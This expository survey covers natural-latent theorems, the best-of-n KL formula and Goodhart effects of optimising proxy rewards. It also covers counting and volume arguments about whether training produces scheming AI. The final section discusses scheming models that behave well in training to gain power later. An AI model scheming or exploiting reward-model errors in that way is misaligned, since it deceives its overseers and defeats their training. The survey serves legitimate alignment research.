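The ratio exceeds 9 only when X₁ and X₂ differ less than once in about 17,000 cases. A search over more ordinary probabilities would find values like 3.9, close to the 4 that the original optimiser found. In that optimiser's worst cases, one of the two original errors was five to ten times the other, which was a hint, since one of them is zero in the lottery example.

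In the discussion, the original authors adjusted Harwood and Gillen's example until its ratio grew without limit, and Harwood and Gillen found their own family of examples that did the same. Replacing 9 with a larger constant therefore would not make the theorem true.

The lottery ticket is not a natural latent because it does not explain why X₁ and X₂ agree. The original post also considered counting mediation as a third error, and its search suggested that the error after resampling would then be at most the sum of the three errors. Harwood and Gillen had a counterexample to that too, with a ratio of 3.39.

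### Repairs

Soon after confirming the problem, the original authors gave a probability of more than 80% that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The theorems in *Natural Latents* use the deterministic version of redundancy from the start, so they did not need the resampling step. But without that step, nobody knew whether the theorems also covered the stochastic cases.

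One proposed repair was to sum over the latent before computing the KL divergence, so that only errors in predictions about X₁ and X₂ would count. Gillen or Harwood asked whether this would make the redundancy conditions trivial. It would, because summing P(X)P(Λ|X₁) over Λ always gives P(X), so every latent would satisfy them with zero error.

A second idea concerned forcing a distribution to satisfy one condition and then another. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the total error, measured from the original distribution, is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the errors from forcing each condition separately. This time they tested the conjecture numerically before trying to prove it. Lorell's calculations refuted the most general version, for arbitrary patterns of dependence, but did not refute the version for the two redundancy conditions, which they then proved with a multiple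 of 1, with help from a language model.

This result is correct, but it doesn't restore the resampling theorem, because a KL divergence averages over its first distribution. In the lottery example, the ticket never wins under the original distribution when X₁ is off, so averaging over that distribution leaves out the huge jump in the chance of a win and gives an error of only 0.01b. The resampled ticket sometimes wins when X₁ is off, so averaging over the resampled distribution includes the jump. That error is 13 times as large when b is one in a million.

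At the end of October 2025, Lorell published a proof that replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each of two distributions, r and s, with their average m = (r + s)/2:

JS(r, s) = ½KL(r‖m) + ½KL(s‖m)

No outcome can be more than twice as likely under r or s as under m, so the logarithms never exceed ln 2. For a fair coin and an observer who rules out tails, the KL divergence is infinite but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22. Its square root also behaves like a distance, in that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The argument about hops therefore works without an expansion. If ε₁ is the error of the condition that resampling makes exact and ε₂ is the error of the other condition, the new error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², which is 9ε when both equal ε. In the lottery example, the error roughly doubles,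 however small b is.

The proof also covers mediation, so resampling does preserve natural latents by this measure. Lorell was unsure whether to use the measure throughout the theory. The KL divergence has a clearer meaning, and the larger conjecture is about KL divergences and entropies.

### The larger conjecture in 2026

Harwood and Gillen continued to work on whether a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. A constant and a copy of X₁ are always available as deterministic latents. The constant's only error is its mediation error, which equals the information that X₁ and X₂ share. The copy's only error is its redundancy error, which equals the uncertainty about X₁ that remains once we know X₂. Harwood and Gillen hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that a stochastic latent's error is always at least a fixed fraction of the smaller of these two errors.

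A commenter ruled this out with one example. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, but the constant and both copies each have an error of k bits.

The numerical evidence was more encouraging. For pairs of yes-or-no variables, Harwood and Gillen used an optimiser to find the best stochastic and the best deterministic latent, and compared the sums of their errors. The worst ratio was about 1.82. For variables with three values, tens of hours of searching gave ratios of about 1.79. A few were larger, but these came from runs where the optimiser got stuck before finding the best latent. In January 2026 they called this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

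A new proof of the result took seven months. Lorell published it in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell did not write the argument out in prose, saying it was unfit for people to read. Another researcher, who had formalised the conjecture independently, confirmed that the Lean proof establishes that version too. The result is therefore true, although the resampling theorem it had rested on is false.

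One participant in the discussion wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one and only the redundancy errors may grow. Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample. In it, X₁ is a fair coin flip, X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁, and the stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability z and is otherwise blank. This latent's redundancy error is z times the uncertainty about X₁ given X₂. A constant latent doesn't qualify because its mediation error is slightly larger than the stochastic latent's. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error at least as large as the whole uncertainty about X₁ given X₂, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's error when z is 1%. The first step of the failed proof used the same blanking trick.

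Other people, mostly working with AI models, have since reduced the constant from 1,771 to 698 and then to 96. They also showed that it can't be below 1.948, which is more than the worst ratio in Harwood and Gillen's searches. Lorell hopes to bring it down to between 2 and 5. The size of the constant matters for the coin of unknown bias. The bias has two redundancy errors of 0.35 and no mediation error, for a total of 0.69, so a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 67. But a latent that always has the same value, and so carries no information about the coin, has an error of only about 2.7. The theorem guarantees a smaller error than that only if its constant is below about 4.

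## When do formulas about optimising a proxy reward hold?

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model (a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer) scores them, and developers keep the answer with the highest score. The score is only a proxy for quality. The simple formula that researchers have long used for how far this selection moves a model from its usual behaviour holds only under certain conditions. The same is true of the natural expectation that selecting harder on the proxy always brings some extra quality. Writing out the integral behind each claim shows what those conditions are.

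### The best-of-n formula

The formula gives the KL divergence of the winning answers from ordinary answers:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, order all possible answers by score and give each a rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two answers tie, the ranks of ordinary answers have a density of 1 everywhere. All n answers fall below rank u with probability u^n, so the winner's rank has density nu^(n−1). The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this density over the winners:

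KL = ∫ nu^(n−1) ln(nu^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫ nu^(n−1) ln u du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The last one equals −1/n, which gives the formula.

The derivation treats each answer as a point in the ranking with zero probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, refute the formula using a model with only two, equally likely answers. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−n). With n = 2, it returns the better answer with probability 0.75, and the KL divergence is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.131.

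| n | True KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

The true value cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, because selection can at most double the probability of the better answer. The formula overestimates the true value because the better answer occupies all the ranks from 0.5 to 1. Selection favours ranks near 1 over ranks near 0.5, and the integral includes this shift even though it doesn't change which answer is selected. Averaging the density over each answer's ranks removes the shift and cannot raise the result, because x ln x is convex. The formula is therefore an upper bound for every model with discrete answers, as Beirami and colleagues prove.

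### How large the error is

The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely comes up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)c, where c is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. This bound can be very loose. With 100 equally likely answers and n = 10, the bound is 1.8, more than the formula's own value of 1.4, but the actual error is about 0.0004. When all answers are equally likely, the formula stays accurate until n approaches the number of answers.

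The KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the highest-scoring answer. Once n is much larger than 1/p, the true value levels off while the formula keeps growing. The true value can also level off earlier. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five answers has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100 the true value is 1.41 but the formula gives 3.62, because the 100 draws almost certainly include the second-best answer but probably not the best.

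Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and the winning answer's probability ε under the original model:

(1 − ε)^n [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] ln([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε)

It treats the winning answer as a single block at the top of the ranking and applies the old integral to everything below. For the model with two answers, it gives 0.179 at n = 2, still well above the true value of 0.131, but 0.687 at n = 10, which is almost exact. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true value. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

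They also tried the estimator on Gemma 9B with four hand-picked prompts. For prompts whose answers varied little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was far too high even when n was about 20, and the estimator was much closer to a tighter upper bound. One version of the test used the answer's probability under the model as the reward, which favours the estimator because the winner is then the most repeatable answer. The results were similar when the reward was brevity.

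### What happens to the studies that used it

Beirami et al. trace the formula through Stiennon et al. (2020), Hilton and Gao (2022), Gao et al. (2023), Go et al. (2023), Scheurer et al. (2023) and Coste et al. (2024). Several of these papers plot reward against KL divergence. In the best known, Gao et al. trained reward models to imitate a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. As they optimised harder against these proxies, the gold model's reward first rose and then fell.

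That finding still holds after the correction. The true KL divergence also increases with n, so the correction moves the points on the graph to the left but keeps them in the same order, and a peak at a given n stays at that n. For long answers, which seldom repeat, the points hardly move. Beirami and colleagues call the earlier curves "conservative" because best-of-n achieved its gains with a smaller KL divergence than the graphs showed. But the gold reward also starts to fall at a smaller KL divergence than the graphs showed, so a safe limit based on such a peak would have been too high.

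The formula is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls it the "conventional" measure of optimisation pressure and applies it up to n = 8,192. The paper's main result is about how the highest gold reward at any n grows with the amount of training data for the reward model. This result doesn't depend on the KL value assigned to each n.

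### How much reward a given KL divergence can buy

Gao and colleagues also found that reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues prove a matching limit for normally distributed rewards. If the rewards have standard deviation σ, a policy (a rule for producing answers) with KL divergence K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). For the best of 1,000 standard normal scores, K is 5.91, which gives a limit of 3.44, compared with an actual average of 3.24.

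*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the simpler approximation √(2 ln n), whose error shrinks to zero very slowly as n grows. At n = 1,000 the approximation gives 3.72, and at n = 1 million it is still about 0.4 too high.

Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, show that the square-root limit holds if the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It fails for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for every such reward, some policy achieves an average reward as high as we like with a KL divergence as small as we like.

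A power law shows how this works. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. We pick a high threshold, raise the probability of exceeding it to 10 divided by the threshold, and leave the rest of the distribution in proportion:

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

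With a standard normal reward, a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise the expected reward by at most 0.024. If the extreme rewards are errors of the reward model, the new policy's answers may be no better than the original ones. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Best-of-n can't easily reach such policies, because a reward above a million would turn up only once in 10¹⁸ draws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that if the tail falls like exp(−x^θ), the average best score grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). Their bound doesn't cover power laws such as the 1/x³ tail above, where the best score grows like the cube root of n. The bound also applies only to the score, not to the true quality.

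### True value plus error

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its true value V and an independent error X. An answer with a very high score probably has some of both, so it seems that selecting on the score must buy at least some true value. To test this, we can integrate over all the ways in which a total of t can arise:

E[V | V + X = t] = ∫ v f(v) g(t − v) dv / ∫ f(v) g(t − v) dv

Here f is the density of the true value and g that of the error. The table gives the result for a standard normal true value and three error distributions: standard normal, Laplace (exponential tails) and Student's t with three degrees of freedom (power-law tails).

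| Total score | Normal error | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With normal error, half of any total is true value, as intuition suggests. With Laplace error, the true value stops rising at 1. With Student's t error, it rises, then falls back towards its average of zero, so an answer with a score of 100 is hardly better than a random one. Normal error with the same variance as the Student's t error, 3, would still leave a quarter of the total as true value, or 25 out of 100, so the larger variance doesn't explain the fall.

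The true value falls back only if the error has the heavier tail. If the true value and the error have the same distribution, each accounts for half the total on average, by symmetry, however heavy their tails are.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains the three columns by how fast the logarithm of the error's density falls. For normal error, it falls faster and faster, so the more extreme the score, the more likely it is to reflect a high true value rather than a large error. For Laplace error, it falls at a constant rate, which gives a plateau. For Student's t error, it falls more and more slowly, until the score gives almost no information about the true value.

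The density in the KL formula also connects this to best-of-n. If Q(u) is the average true value of answers at rank u, then best-of-n gives an average true value of ∫ Q(u) nu^(n−1) du. Gui and colleagues prove that this can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere. In their simulations, with true values spread evenly over a limited range, Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always caused a fall by n = 512, while errors with 30 degrees of freedom caused none. The theory predicts an eventual fall with 30 degrees of freedom too, but at a rate of n^(−1/30). Getting as close to the limit as the 2.5-degree case does at n = 512 would take about 10³² answers.

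### Does a KL penalty help?

When developers train a model on a reward instead of selecting among its answers, they usually subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. For this case, Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

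For normal distributions, this takes two lines to check. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp((V + X)/β). This factor splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so the true values change exactly as they would without any error. If the true values start out standard normal, their average becomes 1/β.

But the argument only works if exp(X/β) has a finite average, and for Laplace error of scale 1 that average is infinite when β is 1 or less. Laplace error isn't heavy-tailed by the paper's definition, yet the true value only approaches 1 as β falls towards 1, the same plateau as in the table. When β is below 1, there is no optimal policy. A policy that selects answers with an error above s gains s + 1 in reward at a KL divergence of s + ln 2, so its reward minus the penalty grows without limit as s increases, while its true value stays at the average.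 The theorem therefore needs error tails that fall faster than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues impose such a condition in a companion theorem about keeping only answers above a threshold.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models' score distributions on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but the result for the larger model, Starling 7B, on random tokens was ambiguous. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) likewise finds a tail close to a truncated normal distribution in 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem.

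Samples of this size provide little information about rarer scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for ordinary text, and had a log-probability of −1,340 under the original model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Selecting the top one in 630,000 ordinary answers would gain far more at the same KL divergence.

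This is good evidence against that exploit, but a search that ignores plausibility was bound to find improbable ones. The sequence has 133 tokens, so its log-probability averages −10.1 per token, close to the −10.4 expected from choosing every token at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. If fluent text with a log-probability of −100 earned an equally high reward, the KL divergence would fall from 13.35 to about 1. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible sequence, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

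### Errors that depend on the answer

Light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the missing condition is independence, since whatever earns an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse. They show in a footnote that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every true value. In their example, the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold goes to 0 as the threshold rises.

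Integrating gives a limit of 1 instead. The average true value is 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at 100. Between −1 and 1 the error is equally large everywhere, so a high total still favours the largest true value in that range. The example still supports the paper's point, because the true value stays bounded.

Optimising a proxy does more damage when the worst answers have the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal but its spread depends on the true value, extreme scores come from the answers whose error varies most. If those are bad answers, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar result for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose half the answers are correct and the scores in each group are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard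 deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. A correct answer outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time, but the share of answers that are correct falls from 67% at a score of 2 to 14% at 4 and 0.07% at 6.

### How often best-of-n fails in practice

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. They found few, all in code generation. They also generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy never fell reliably as n grew. But when one of them was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256.

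Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that true reward fell more readily. They tested reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and true reward typically rose at first and then declined as the number of answers, n, grew to 1,024. The two results need not conflict, because they concern different parts of the ranking. With 32 answers, 28% of winners come from the top 1% of scores, whereas with 1,024 practically all do. Hsu and colleagues also use "heavy tail" differently from Kwa and colleagues, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum possible reward. Their advice to select more cautiously when tails are heavy is therefore not a test of Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

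One remedy is to favour high scores less strongly. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) study a version of best-of-n that picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, and find that it reduces the harm from a poor reward model. Gui and colleagues instead cap n, after checking on answers of known quality whether the highest-scoring ones are better than average. They warn against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the largest n tested, because if it starts to fall only in the top 0.1% of scores, the fall has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

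## What do arguments from counting or volume measure?

Unlike best-of-n, which selects among one model's answers, training selects among models. It adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers that control its behaviour) until the network scores well on the training data. Many different networks score well, so some researchers try to predict which kind training will produce by asking which kind is most common. The answer depends on what they count. If they measure volumes instead, a few rare directions can determine the result.

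### The counting argument for scheming

A scheming model behaves well during training as a way of gaining power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the argument that training is likely to produce one:

- A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
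- A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour now helps it to pursue that goal later.
- More schemers than non-schemers therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and has doubts about it. It assumes that training is equally likely to pick any individual model. That is like predicting that Bob will eat Chinese food because his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, when Bob may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason why training would avoid them. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is aware of its situation, somewhat better than humans, and trained by standard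 methods on long real-world tasks.

Training can offset even a large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals, because each step can rule out many goals. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each step at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 steps shrink the set by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This offsets the ratio only if training removes a larger share of the schemer-like goals than of the others. If each step removes half of both groups, the ratio stays at 2¹⁰⁰. Reward alone can't separate two models that earn the same reward, so Carlsmith also considers other pressures, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

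### The same argument applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning falsely predicts that training an ordinary network will nearly always make it overfit. There are "more" networks that overfit because they can give any answers on new data, while networks that generalise have to give the right ones.

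Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 10⁸ possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(10⁸ − 992) functions fit the training data perfectly. They tried to calculate the share of these functions that also solve more than half of the other problems, but their software rounded it to zero. The share is easy to estimate with logarithms. It is roughly 2^N × 19,999^(−N/2), where N = 10⁸, or 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet the network did generalise, and wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalise better.

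Belrose and Pope cite "poisoned" networks as evidence that networks can represent the bad functions, in answer to a possible reply that they can't. Researchers trained these networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. The networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training gave 98.5% test accuracy.

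Poisoned networks prove that networks can represent some bad functions. But specifying one of the functions in the addition example takes 1.43 billion bits. A network with 10 million 32-bit parameters has only 320 million bits, so it can represent almost none of them.

Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour one. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

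### Functions or parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had given an earlier version of the argument, agreed that it is a mistake to count functions. He said that his own argument counts programs or parameter settings, and that such a count correctly predicts generalisation.

A single artificial neuron can show the difference. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. Each of w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. The training data contain every input except (1, 1), all labeled 0. Two functions fit these data: "always 0", and AND, which outputs 1 only for (1, 1).

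- If we count functions, each has a probability of 50%.
- If we count settings, 12 of the 27 give "always 0" and only one gives AND, so "always 0" has a probability of 92%.

Simple functions tend to have more parameter settings because they leave more parameters free. A commenter on the post gave the example of a one-megabyte program. If memorised answers fill half the file, about 4 million bits are free. A rule that fits into a kilobyte leaves almost 8 million bits free, so it has about 2^4,000,000 times as many versions.

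Counting settings still requires choosing a measure, which sets how much weight each setting gets. If the neuron's three parameters are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the settings that give "always 0" have 13 times the total weight of those that give AND. If b is restricted to between −0.1 and 0.1, they have about 660 times the weight.

### Does this rescue the argument about scheming?

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, Steven Byrnes argues that free bits also favour schemers. A program needs bits to specify the goal of being helpful. It is shorter if it takes as its goal whatever happens to be in a certain part of memory, and almost all the goals it could then end up with are bad. Byrnes also stresses that the argument starts from a model already capable of planning and deception. For such a model, every goal is compatible with the training data, because scheming produces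 the right answers.

Byrnes accepts that scheming takes more computation than honesty and that this counts against scheming, but perhaps only very slightly. One reader had grudgingly rated the post +9 for its point about overfitting, then lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

The same reader still objected that counting possibilities adds nothing to the argument once some have more weight than others. An experiment from 2023 supports this objection. An agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, but it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, although an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the new data. Byrnes replies that agents of this kind can't scheme, so their success is weak evidence about models that can.

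Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope using the Bob example again. Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, although his town has ten cinemas for every golf course. We would have been wrong to guess that he saw a film, but we would still know little about which restaurant he chose. Carlsmith argues that to rule out schemers, we need to know what training favours and whether schemers have it, and we can't learn that from the failed prediction about overfitting.

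Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. Counting goals assumes that a model has a separate slot for its goal, which training fills independently of everything else. In their view, training produces behaviour, and a goal is only a convenient description of that behaviour.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much depends on the choice of what to treat as uniform. In the paradox, that choice changes the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

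- If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

A simulation would confirm any of the three answers, depending on which of the three methods its writer chose. A commenter objected that almost any reasonable measure over goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless we build friendliness into the measure. The post's author replied by analogy that very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should get less weight the further the measure is from how training works.

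For neural networks, Belrose suggested using the distribution from which developers draw a network's parameters before training as the measure. The probability that a network drawn from this distribution behaves in a given way is a definite number, so we can try to calculate it.

### How to compute a volume

Let r be the distance a trained network's parameters can move in a straight line before its behaviour changes by more than some limit. If every point between the network and this boundary is also within the limit, the volume of the region inside the boundary is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions, where d is the number of parameters. The power d appears because volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius.

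The average of r^d can be very different from the average of r raised to the power d. Suppose d = 1,000 and r is 1 in almost every direction but 1.1 in one direction in a billion. The average radius is 1.0000000001, and its thousandth power is still almost exactly 1. But 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ is 2.5 × 10⁴¹, so the rare directions contribute about 10³² times as much volume as all the others combined. A sample of a million random directions would miss them 99.9% of the time. Every sampled direction would then have r = 1, with no sign that the resulting volume estimate was wrong.

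Smooth shapes cause the same problem. Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 100. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of the semi-axes. But a random direction has a component along all the short axes, which limit the radius in that direction to about 1.41. The volume estimated from a typical direction is therefore too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

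Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found this fault in an earlier method by Huang and colleagues. They also give a formula for the spread of the samples, in which the variance of the logarithm of r^n is n³/(2(n + 2)) times the squared coefficient of variation of the curvatures, where n is the number of parameters. Their derivation gives n² instead of n³. For the ellipsoid above, the printed formula predicts a standard deviation of about 300 orders of magnitude, and the corrected one predicts about 10.

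A simulation with a few hundred directions would show the difference. The error doesn't affect the paper's estimates, but it makes the underlying problem look easier to notice than it is. The ellipsoid's samples agree with one another to within tens of orders of magnitude, yet all of them are too low by about 800 orders of magnitude or more.

### The probability of drawing a trained network at random

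To reduce the underestimate, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and then correct for having done so. In the ellipsoid, stretching each random direction by a factor of 100 along the long axes makes every sample give exactly the right volume. For a real network, they estimate which directions are flat from the squared gradients that Adam, a training algorithm, already records.

Although the true volume is unknown, comparing estimates can still show which of two versions of the method is better. Each version's estimate is right on average and never negative, so by Markov's inequality it has at most one chance in 10^m of being m or more orders of magnitude too high. When the two estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, the higher one is almost certainly closer to the truth.

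They applied the method to Pythia-31M, a small language model, and defined the region as all networks whose predictions differ from Pythia-31M's by a KL divergence of less than 0.01. They estimated that randomly drawn initial parameters have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region.

This amounts to about 39 bits of information for each of the network's 31 million parameters, while storing a parameter at ordinary precision takes only 32 bits. The estimate may still be far too low, and the initial distribution also makes large trained weights extremely improbable. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

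The estimated volume shrank as Pythia-31M trained, which fits the idea that the network was absorbing information. Another comparison was between an ordinary image classifier of 3.4 million parameters and a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the larger estimated volume for much of training, but the smaller one after about 30,000 steps. At about the same point, the loss on validation data and the loss on the poisoning data moved far apart. The poisoned network's final volume was smaller, as expected if networks that generalise occupy more of parameter space.

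However, each of these numbers is in effect a lower bound, and a higher lower bound doesn't guarantee a larger volume. Without the correction for flat directions, a single sample dominated the estimate for the ordinary classifier, and it came close to the corrected values. The comparison is more convincing because the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume both with and without the correction.

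### A basin that is not a bowl

Near a solution, researchers often approximate the loss (the error that training minimises) by a quadratic function, so that the low-loss region is an ellipsoid and its volume follows from the curvatures. This fails even for some functions of two parameters. Take the loss x²y² on the square where x and y run from 0 to 1. It is zero along both axes. The loss is below ε wherever xy is below √ε, and integrating gives the area of that region:

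√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the region with loss below ε has an area of 0.056. The curvature at the origin is zero in every direction, so the quadratic approximation there is zero everywhere and gives the whole square, an area of 1. At (½, 0), an equally good solution, the loss rises like y²/4, so the approximation gives a strip of area 0.02, about a third of the true area. Sampling ten thousand random points in the square would estimate the true area to within about 0.002.

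The next table compares this loss with an ordinary bowl, x² + y². The slope is the power of ε with which the area shrinks at that point.

| ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² | Slope for x²y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.056 | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0010 | 0.45 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |

The bowl's slope is always 1. The slope for x²y² approaches ½, but so slowly that it comes within 0.01 of ½ only once ε has shrunk to about 10⁻⁴³.

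### The exponent in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes models whose solutions can be degenerate in this way. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) states its law for the volume of the region with loss within ε of the minimum, as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

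The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. For x²y², λ is ½ and m is 2, which is why the area includes a logarithm. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that if the loss is quadratic, λ is half the rank of the matrix of curvatures. At the origin of x²y² the rank is 0, so this rule would give λ as 0 instead of ½.

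For a model with d parameters, λ is at most d/2. Levine explains that after n training examples, the expected error on new data is about λ/n, so a smaller λ means better generalisation. This relation is exact for Bayesian learning, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it fits the data, but not for gradient descent, the method used to train real networks.

The exponent λ also avoids part of the dispute about measures. If we express one parameter in units ten times smaller, every volume becomes ten times as large, but λ stays the same. More generally, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that smooth changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged.

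But λ describes only the limit of small ε and leaves out the constant c. Suppose one region has volume 10⁻²⁰ × ε^(1/2) and another has volume ε⁵. The first has a much smaller exponent but is larger only when ε is below about 0.00004. This is one reason Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself.

When they varied the limit on KL divergence for Pythia-31M, they found that the volume shrank with a slope of about n/2, as it would for a bowl with no flat directions. They suggest that their use of KL divergence or of a Gaussian initial distribution explains why this slope is higher than estimates of the learning coefficient in real networks, which are always below n/2.

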